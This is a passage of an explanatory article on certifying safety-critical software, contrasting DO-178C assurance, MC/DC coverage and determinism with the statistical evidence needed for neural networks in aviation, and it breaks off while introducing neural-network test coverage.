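# Certifying AI for military systems and critical infrastructure: how testing a probabilistic system differs from assuring deterministic software

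## How conventional safety-critical software is certified

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the rules for its use. An airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers. Military aircraft, railway signals and power station protection systems go through comparable approvals, though military bodies often approve their own systems. The authority cannot observe a system over decades of use before deciding, so it relies on evidence that the developer has prepared: plans, requirements, analyses, test results and records of who checked what. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in the system's safety.

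Engineers developed the current methods for certifying safety-critical software over about three decades from 1980, for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, are now candidates for some of the same jobs, and much of the difficulty in approving them comes from the assumptions behind the older methods. Civil aviation has a strict and thoroughly documented version of those methods.

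The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as the computer scientist John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The guidance for the software part is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. The first edition dates from 1982, and the 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite whose structure survives today. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a means of showing compliance and in principle allows developers to propose others, but those who choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using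 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA document as far as practicable.

### Random failure and design error

Engineers call it random failure when a hydraulic pump wears out or a solder joint cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of pumps is fairly stable, so engineers can measure it and design around it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft system safety, distinguishes random failure from error. Leaving aside mistakes by crews and mechanics, an error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Such an error can cause a failure, but it is present in every copy of the system from the start.

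The distinction matters because redundancy, the standard defence against random failure, relies on failures being independent. Suppose a component fails about once in a million flight hours, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the two failures are independent, multiplying these figures shows that the aircraft loses both units about once in a billion hours. But if both units run the same program and it contains a mistake, the input that makes one unit fail makes the other fail at the same moment, so the multiplication no longer applies.

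Engineers call this a systematic failure. In 2005, one caused a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 to make manoeuvres its pilots had not commanded. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the FAA traced the event to a software error that let the unit supplying air and motion data accept readings from an accelerometer that had already failed. The testers had not considered every possible input condition.

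Having separate teams write separate programs helps less than one might hope. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently written programs were individually very reliable, yet failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using separate teams also doesn't protect against a wrong requirement, because every team will implement it.

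People have long disagreed about whether software has a failure rate at all. Rushby argues in *Aircraft Software Certification* that it is perfectly reasonable to speak of a probability of failure per demand or per hour, because whether a bug causes a failure depends on circumstances. Daniels and Tudor think the usual models assume far too much. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed on 29 February 2020. I think these positions are compatible. The example suggests that a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated pattern of use, and those first four years of observation did not include a 29 February.

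### How severity sets the evidence

An aircraft manufacturer starts by listing how each function could fail and how severe the result would be. The FAA sorts these failure conditions into five classes, each with a limit on average probability per flight hour. The class also determines the assurance level of any software involved, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the developer must produce.

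| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight extra workload or discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
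| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The limit of one in a billion came from rougher estimates than its precision suggests. According to the FAA, British regulators preparing for Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set the allowance for all system causes together at one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

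Rushby gives another derivation. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, the probability of each must stay near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for none to be likely in the life of the type. Modern fleets are far larger, and a type that flew a hundred million hours with a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would be expected to have ten catastrophes. The FAA has kept the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, and it does not treat the figure as a target for accident rates. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

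For hardware, the severity of a failure sets a numerical target that an analyst can try to meet with component data. For software, it sets a level of development rigour. According to the FAA, developers used to find design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, which still works for simple systems, but complex systems have too many states to test them all. Developers of complex systems therefore use development assurance, which is disciplined work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, DO-178C warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

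Industries outside aviation grade their safety functions in a similar way. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. For a function that works continuously, level 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times more, reaching between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at level 1. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the chance of failing when called must be between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at level 4, and between one in a hundred and one in ten at level 1. IEC 61508 also gives statistical methods a larger role than DO-178C does. It recommends probabilistic testing of software, though it states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate in this way.

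### From requirements to code

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft has ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift after landing so that its weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. Opening them fully in flight could be catastrophic. The aircraft's safety assessment would therefore produce a system requirement that the spoilers open only on the ground, and assign part of the job of enforcing it to Level A software.

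DO-178C applies from this point. The developer first writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. One might be to command the spoilers open when the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled the lever or the wheels are turning above a set speed. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what the developer must then show. Even at Level D, high-level requirements must be accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace back to them. At Level C, they must also be verifiable and follow a written standard, and their algorithms must be accurate.

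At Level C and above, the developer also writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. For example, "on the ground" might become a rule that both wheel-load sensors have read above a threshold for three successive cycles. Some of the details, such as the choice of three cycles, are not in any system requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer must pass them to the safety assessors because a three-cycle delay could affect their assessment.

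Developers then write the source code, and reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements. A compiler turns it into executable code for the target computer, which will run it in flight. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code, and every requirement must have at least one test. The tests cover normal use and robustness, meaning behaviour under abnormal inputs. These reviews and tests are part of verification, which checks that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements fit the real need, and DO-178C leaves validation of the system requirements to the aircraft-level process.

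Traceability holds the chain together: a recorded link from each requirement to design, code and tests, and back again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the two directions. Going forward, an auditor can pick any requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Going backward, the auditor can pick any piece of code and ask which requirement it serves. Code that serves none is a finding against the developer even if it works perfectly. (Zietsman's larger purpose is to promote a framework for documents that govern AI systems, but this part of the account is conventional.)

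Configuration control ensures that evidence such as test reports applies to the version of the software in the aircraft. Every version of every item has a label, problem reports stay open until someone resolves them, and changes need review. The developer must also control the tools because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, a different version of a compiler might produce slightly different code from the same source.

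Higher levels add objectives, and they also add independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. Rushby counts the objectives in DO-178B, and the annex tables of DO-178C changed the totals only modestly:

| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 65 | 69 | Statement and decision |
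| C | 57 | 62 | Statement |
| D | 28 | 26 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The step from Level B to Level A seems very small given that Level A's permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower. Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds concerns confidence in the evidence, and that it requires no new property of the software itself.

### Structural coverage and MC/DC

A team could test every requirement and still leave parts of the program untested. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that different programmers write different code from the same requirement, and a tester working from the requirement does not know which version exists. For example, a requirement to detect a red light could become a check that the red lamp is lit, or a check that neither green nor yellow is lit. So after running the requirement-based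 tests, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal structure the tests exercised.

Statement coverage, the weakest form, requires that every statement run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show its limits with a short code fragment. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. The second adds 1 to z if z equals 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line.

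Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. This is better, but a tester can achieve it for the decision "A or B" by keeping B false and switching A. Those tests would pass even if the code checked only A.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the aircraft is on the ground, B that the pilot has pulled the lever, and C that the wheels are turning fast enough. Four tests suffice:

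| Test | A: on ground | B: lever pulled | C: wheels turning | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Open |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay closed |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay closed |
| 4 | True | False | True | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. MC/DC can therefore cut the number of tests from eight to four for three conditions, and from about a billion to 31 for thirty, which is why NASA recommends it where testing every combination is impractical.

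Four tests cover only half of the eight possible combinations, so they can miss a mistake. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", all four tests above would pass, but the spoilers would open in flight whenever the wheels were turning, as they are just after take-off. Replacing test 2 with one in which the aircraft is airborne, the lever is untouched and the wheels are turning would expose the mistake. The new set would still satisfy MC/DC, because tests 2 and 4 would now show the effect of A. A good tester reading the requirement would probably think of that case, but MC/DC does not require it.

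Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. If the tests leave code unexercised, the team has to find out why. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. Requirement-based tests can show that intended functions work, but only examining the code's structure helps to detect unintended ones.

Rushby argues that MC/DC also indirectly forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from requirements will reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. A replacement technique that tested the code just as thoroughly, but did nothing to ensure detailed requirements or reveal unreachable code, might weaken certification without anyone noticing. In an industry survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision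 Coverage*, many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

Coverage does not measure reliability. Even complete MC/DC does not establish a program's probability of failure, because it does not account for how often each situation arises in service or whether the requirements were right.

### Where the method assumes determinism

A deterministic program gives the same outputs whenever it receives the same inputs in the same internal state. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. The failure might look random to an observer who saw only the inputs, but it will recur at the same point if the counter is reset and the sequence is repeated.

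Testing is the part of certification that most obviously depends on software being deterministic. A test case fixes the inputs and the expected result, and a pass remains valid evidence about that version of the program. The certification authority or an independent reviewer can repeat the test and should get the same result. If results could vary between runs, one pass would be only a single sample, and the tester would need a rule for how many samples are enough, which DO-178C does not include for ordinary tests.

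Regression testing, the repetition of old tests after a change, also depends on determinism. The FAA requires developers who modify approved software to do a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what the team must verify again. This saves a lot of work, but only because engineers can trace the effects of a change through the software and can attribute a new result from an old test to that change.

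Flight software usually runs in fixed time slots, and the developer must also show that each task finishes within its slot even on the slowest path through the code. This requires loops with known limits and hardware with predictable delays. Showing this is already hard on modern processors, where other programs that ran recently can change the contents of the memory cache and so the speed of a task.

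For many of the objectives, a reviewer reads the source code and judges whether it implements the low-level requirements. At Levels A and B, the reviewer must be independent of the code's author. Review works only if a competent engineer can tell from the code what the program will do. Determinism alone doesn't ensure this, because a program can give the same output for the same input every time and still be unreadable.

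### The safety argument behind the objectives

DO-178C lists objectives but contains very little explanation of why meeting them should make an aircraft safe. Some industries require that reasoning in writing, as a safety case. Holloway and Graydon take their definition of a safety case from a British military standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, supports these with evidence, and declares the assumptions behind the argument.

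Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the safety case implicit in DO-178C. Their top-level claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are about correctness, which implies safety only if a separate process has already identified everything that safety requires and written it into the system requirements. DO-178C helps the developer implement those requirements accurately, including any mistakes in them.

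A search for the reasons why individual DO-178C objectives suffice found few. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belongs at one level and not another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace an objective with something equivalent, because judging equivalence requires knowing what the original was for.

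Rushby sees strengths and weaknesses in both approaches. A standard draws on decades of collective experience and sets a solid minimum, but it changes slowly and may fit an unusual system badly. A safety case can fit one system closely, but it depends on the quality of one team's argument. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

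### Process evidence and failure rates

Critics have long questioned why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. The regulations set limits on failure rates, but the evidence for software concerns correctness, and developers produce more of it at higher levels. Testing cannot show the failure rate directly, because nobody can run enough failure-free hours before approval to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Public data on the defect rates achieved at each level are also lacking, so there is no direct way to check that Level A software does better than Level B.

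Rushby presents an answer that goes back to Antonia Bertolino, Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. No assessor can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can hold a degree of belief that it is, and can reasonably hold a higher one after Level A work than after Level B. Since a perfect program never fails, the chance of failure on a given demand is:

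P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, if not perfect)

If an assessor judges that a program has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, and that an imperfect program would fail once in ten thousand demands, the estimated chance of failure on any one demand is one in ten million. More evidence of correctness lowers the chance of imperfection, and so the chance of failure. DO-178C's assurance levels could work this way, but the calculation does not show that they do, because the chance of imperfection is a judgement and DO-178C offers no way of measuring it.

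The usual reply is therefore to cite the service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had yet been attributed to software error, although there had been lesser accidents and incidents. He also credited software with a large gain in safety, because systems that warn crews of approaching terrain had largely eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

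Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, have since killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The code met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. It is fair to say the failure lay in the safety assessment, which is outside the scope of DO-178C, and the standard still has a very good record of guarding against software that departs from its requirements. But passengers' safety depends on the whole process, and the accidents arose where Holloway and Graydon had said the method relies on something outside itself.

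It is also hard to know how much of the safety record is due to DO-178C. Rushby lists other possible causes: investigators study every accident and feed the lessons back into the rules, a small number of experienced companies build most of the systems, and aircraft designs change slowly, in generations ten or twenty years apart. The FAA also approves engineers inside those companies to oversee the work throughout development. No one has tested whether the DO-178C objectives would produce the same record without these other factors.

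## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, whose results depend on numbers called weights. Engineers choose how the steps of the calculation fit together, and a training program sets the weights. The engineers first collect example inputs with the right answers attached, such as photographs in which people have drawn a box around every aircraft. Starting from random weights, the program runs the network on some of the examples and measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program may repeat this millions of times. The engineers then test the network on examples they kept out of training, and freeze the weights.

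Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that a neural network that looks for objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second could have around 100 million weights. Engineers do not write these weights by hand, and the requirements do not list them.

People who write about certifying such networks often call the obstacle non-determinism, meaning that the same input to the same system can give different outputs. Some AI systems do behave this way, but people also use the word for four other problems that would remain even if every run gave the same result. Zietsman, for example, writes that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output, and gives as the first reason that the network's behaviour does not follow directly from a requirements document. That is a real difficulty,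 but it does not affect whether the outputs are repeatable.

### Outputs that vary between runs

Language models are the clearest case of variation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the pick can stray from the most probable token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated requests should give identical text.

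In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The lab ran the same prompt, a request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

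The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In one experiment, researchers added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's answer depends on how busy the server is. The server groups requests from different users into batches, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable moments, but the lab found that this is not the cause when a language model answers a request. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of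 simultaneous requests, but no user controls what the others send.

When the researchers forced the same order of additions at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a test with a smaller model, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the use of the same method in a widely available serving program. Changing the equipment can still alter the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in answers after changes in the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs).

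An image classifier in an aircraft is much easier to make repeatable. It calculates a score for each possible label and picks the highest, with no random draw. It can run on a dedicated computer, with one compiled program and a fixed batch size. Once its weights are frozen, it will normally give the same output for the same image every time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe the outputs of such systems as "neither random nor unpredictable" in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A simple network also performs the same operations whatever the image shows, which makes it easier to fit into the fixed time slots of flight software.

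Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, makes sampling repeatable, and fixing the order of the arithmetic removes the remaining variation between runs. But a repeatable network can still give the same wrong output every time it receives the same input.

### The statistical link between requirement and implementation

Reviewers cannot check a learned component's weights line by line against a detailed requirement, such as finding 99% of aircraft within a certain range. Engineers choose data to represent that task, and training finds weights that perform well on the data. The evidence that the weights meet the requirement is a measured error rate and an argument that this rate will hold for new inputs.

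EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight software, worked out a form of that argument in two joint projects called CoDANN. The first used visual landing guidance as its example and led to a 2020 report that EASA described as a first major step in defining learning assurance. Learning assurance replaces part of the evidence normally drawn from design and code with evidence about data, training and the trained model. The second project used a system that looks for other air traffic.

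The argument relies on generalisation bounds, mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data used to train it. Cima and colleagues give a classical example:

gap ≤ √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails because the examples were unrepresentative. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns a network of that design could fit. The best general estimate of d grows somewhat faster than the number of weights times the number of layers.

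This bound is nearly useless for large networks. Even if d is no bigger than the number of weights, a network with 100 million weights would need about 350 billion independent examples to guarantee a gap of no more than five percentage points. Developers need tighter bounds, or bounds that use results from a separate test set, and Cima and colleagues allow for both.

The bound depends on the design of the network and the data, but not on how the engineers arrived at the weights, so the training process is in theory irrelevant. This is surprising to anyone used to DO-178C, which emphasises process. Cima and colleagues would still keep some evidence about training, such as a smooth fall in the error, but only as a sanity check.

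A statistical link also changes what a failed test means. If conventional software gives the wrong output for a specified input, it has a defect, and somebody must fix it or justify leaving it. A network that misses one aircraft in a test set of ten thousand may still be well within its requirement. The bound limits the average error but doesn't show which inputs the network will get wrong.

### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

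An engineer can write down the complete rule for opening ground spoilers, but nobody has done the same for detecting a pedestrian. A child may be standing behind a parked car with only their legs visible, someone may be pushing a bicycle, or a bus may have a life-size photograph of a person on its side. A requirement could settle each of these cases, but there will be others, and even a very long list in English would not tell a programmer which patterns of pixels to accept. This difficulty is usually why developers choose machine learning.

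The labelled examples therefore specify much of the behaviour that detailed requirements would specify in conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements, the usual form of an engineering requirement. If the people labelling the images overlooked everyone pushing a bicycle, a network could score perfectly on a test set with the same omission and still be dangerous. A systematic omission in a million images is also much harder to find than an error in a written requirement, which a reviewer can read in a minute.

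The announcement of the first CoDANN report, preserved in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), lists among the challenges the difficulty of keeping a full description of the intended function and the lack of any guarantee against unintended functions. The two are closely related because, without a complete statement of what a system should do, an assessor has no firm basis for calling other behaviour unintended.

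Some learned systems can be tested against the conventional algorithm they replace. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs far more computation. The older algorithm can in principle supply the expected answer for any input a tester chooses.

### Why one test says little about its neighbours

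Suppose the spoiler software treats the wheels as turning fast enough above 72 knots. A tester would try speeds just below and just above 72, and perhaps 150. They wouldn't need to try 140 as well, because they can see from the code that it handles every speed above the threshold the same way.

A classifier also has thresholds, but no one decided where to put them. A 12-megapixel colour image consists of 36 million numbers, and the boundary between "aircraft" and "no aircraft" runs through a space with that many dimensions. If the network scores an image at 2.31 for "bird" and 2.30 for "aircraft", a tiny change in the image could reverse the answer. In the Feynman experiment, changes as small as rounding differences switched eight of 1,000 answers to another birthplace, although the question was always the same. Haze or sensor noise disturbs an image by far more than a rounding error, and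 an adversary can search for disturbances that change the answer.

Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct under such disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model given similar inputs will respond consistently. A good network usually does, but consistency is not guaranteed for any particular pair of images, and they also list unintended behaviour in unusual conditions among the obstacles to certification. A passed test therefore shows that the network handles that one image and adds one success to an average, but it does not cover a whole class of inputs as a test at 150 knots does.

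### When the test data do not match the use

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. A pedestrian detector that is right 99% of the time by day and 80% of the time at night would score about 98% on a test set with 95% daytime images. In a vehicle that spends half its driving time in the dark, the same detector would be right less than 90% of the time.

Engineers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. The bounds in CoDANN II assume that the examples are independent samples from the conditions the network will meet in service. Cima and colleagues say that any performance guarantee requires checking that inputs fit the right distribution. Developers must therefore state the range of conditions in which the system should work, called its operating domain, and collect data that represent it. Conditions can also change after approval, so someone has to keep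 monitoring them.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies an unsolved problem in EASA's approach, which gives developers objectives but little guidance on how to define the operating domain and trace it down to the network. This is difficult partly because a written description of the domain is much less detailed than an image. "Daylight, visibility above five kilometres" covers snowfields, low sun and dirty lenses, but a data set could fit that description while containing hardly any of them.

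Conventional software can also fail in conditions that nobody tested, as the program that mishandled 29 February did. But an engineer can read that program's code to check whether it has a leap-year rule, whereas an engineer cannot tell from a network's weights that its training data included no examples of snow.

### Is a deployed network ordinary software?

The aviation industry's main committee on certifying AI has described these systems in two ways that appear to contradict each other. EUROCAE and its American partner, the engineering standards body SAE International, set up the joint committee in 2019. Its charter, which EUROCAE still publishes in *WG-114*, calls for common-sense ways to certify AI systems, which "unlike other avionics software" have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". In 2025 the committee gave the FAA a presentation on its draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983.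 The presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, states that a deployed machine-learning model "is software", and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

The later description better fits the systems the draft covers, which do not keep learning after deployment. A frozen network is a file with a version number, so engineers can put it under configuration control, rerun an old test and expect the same result. Calling it fundamentally non-deterministic would suggest that they cannot, and might lead a developer to spend money on repeatability that the system already has.

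The charter, however, covers AI in aviation generally, and a system that keeps learning in flight could answer the same input differently a week later. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI for this reason and will begin by approving only learned AI. The charter is also right that these systems differ in an important way from other avionics software, although "non-determinism" is a poor name for the difference.

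Elsewhere in the same presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and acceptable error. "Correct" in the 2025 wording therefore means that a network makes mistakes at a tolerable rate. Approval is still a yes-or-no decision, but the evidence for it is statistical.

### Which links of the chain survive

Before drafting a standard, the committee compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the usual way of developing machine learning. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found them inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. SAE International published this gap analysis in April 2021 as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE published it in Europe as *ER-022*.

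According to the committee's 2025 summary of the analysis, a machine learning design comes from data. The design is too complex for people to understand directly, and its detailed part, which a machine produced, does not trace directly to the function's requirements.

The damage is fairly local. The committee keeps the existing system-level process above the learned component and the existing software and hardware standards below it, and wants new rules only for the part in between. Applied to the chain of evidence in DO-178C, that gives roughly the following picture:

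| Link | With a learned component |
|---|---|
| System requirement to component requirement | Survives, though the requirement may now be an error rate within an operating domain |
| Component requirement to detailed design | Breaks, because training sets the weights and no single weight serves an identifiable requirement |
| Detailed design to source code | Survives if an exact description of the trained network serves as the design |
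| Source code to executable code | Survives |
| Requirement to test | Survives in part: testers can measure performance, but one case settles little |
| Any piece of the program back to a requirement | Works for the code that runs the network, but not for the weights |

This helps explain why the least critical software is the easiest place to start. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies fine-grained traceability and suitable coverage measures as the points where machine learning conflicts with the standards, and proposes Level D as a way to deploy it soon under the existing rules. Level D requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, so the most troublesome objectives mostly don't apply.

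At higher levels, a developer might satisfy the wording of an objective but miss its purpose, a risk that the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) raises about existing standards in general. For example, a single test could meet a structural coverage requirement and reveal almost nothing. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

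### Moving a trained network onto flight hardware

According to the table, the design-to-code link holds only if the developer can show that the network on the aircraft's computer is still, for practical purposes, the one that passed the tests. This takes some work because engineers train networks on powerful GPUs, while an aircraft needs a much smaller and more predictable computer. No authority has certified the training software either, and TensorFlow, one common framework, contained more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021.

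Several things can go wrong on the way. Two programs may handle the edges of an image differently, or use the same name for settings with slightly different meanings. Developers also often shrink a network to fit, by deleting weights that contribute little or replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. Cima and colleagues warn that converting to integers after training fundamentally changes the model, and recommend making such changes during training so that later tests apply to the shrunken version.

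They also describe three standards for calling two networks "the same". The strictest requires identical output for every possible input, which they consider probably unreachable. A weaker standard requires that the outputs never differ by more than a small amount, and the weakest requires only that the outputs agree on average across the conditions of use.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turned the middle option into a procedure. They define semantics preservation to mean that the version on the flight computer implements an exact description of the network and still meets every performance limit that the trained version met. The description records each operation, how the operations connect and the final weights, and leaves out everything that only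 training needs.

The loosest description of a network gives only the mathematics. A stricter one adds the number formats and what happens when a result is too big for them, such as when an 8-bit integer that stops at 127 has to hold 128. A still stricter one fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, the same step that made the Feynman answers identical. The strictest also assigns each operation to particular hardware, and the two versions should then match to the last bit. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX, a popular format for exchanging networks, mostly supplies the mathematics and sometimes leaves out critical details even of that.

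Since an exact match between the flight version and the trained version is so demanding, the team works with an error budget. One of their networks estimates the weight of a helicopter. Its average error on 4,288 test samples was 0.053, and the designer's limit was 0.07. If the flight version never differs from the trained version by more than 0.017 on those samples, its average error cannot exceed 0.07. The team repeated this calculation for eight measures of performance and kept the smallest allowance, 0.008.

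On an embedded processor with 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference was 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the allowed difference. On a server, the team also tried shorter number formats. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers passed with a largest difference of 0.003. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps fewer significant digits and failed with a difference of 0.02. Integers passed at 14 bits but failed at 12.

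These results are encouraging, but they come from small networks that estimate a single quantity. The check also covered only the test samples, so it does not prove that the difference stays within the allowance for every input. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof to future work. An image classifier would add another difficulty, because a tiny difference in scores can change the label when two labels are nearly tied.

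Cima and colleagues suggest a way round much of this. Their bounds do not depend on how the developer obtained the network, so the developer can measure the final version on the flight computer and base the guarantee on that. But a flight computer handles one stream of live data and may take a very long time to work through a large test set. Computing power is already scarce. They say the ordinary processors that come with certification evidence are too slow for networks that interpret camera images, and that GPU makers keep secret many of the details an assessor would need.

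## Measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested

A team testing conventional flight software can see which lines and decisions its tests have exercised, and then examine the rest. Developers of a learned component need something similar, because a high score on a thousand test images means little if the images are nearly alike. Researchers have proposed some measures that count the parts of the network the tests activate, and others that count the conditions of use the tests include.

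### Why code coverage is uninformative

A neuron is a small unit of a network's calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule before passing the number on. The most common rule, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs, x and y, and two such neurons, A and B:

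A = max(0, x − y)

B = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = A + B

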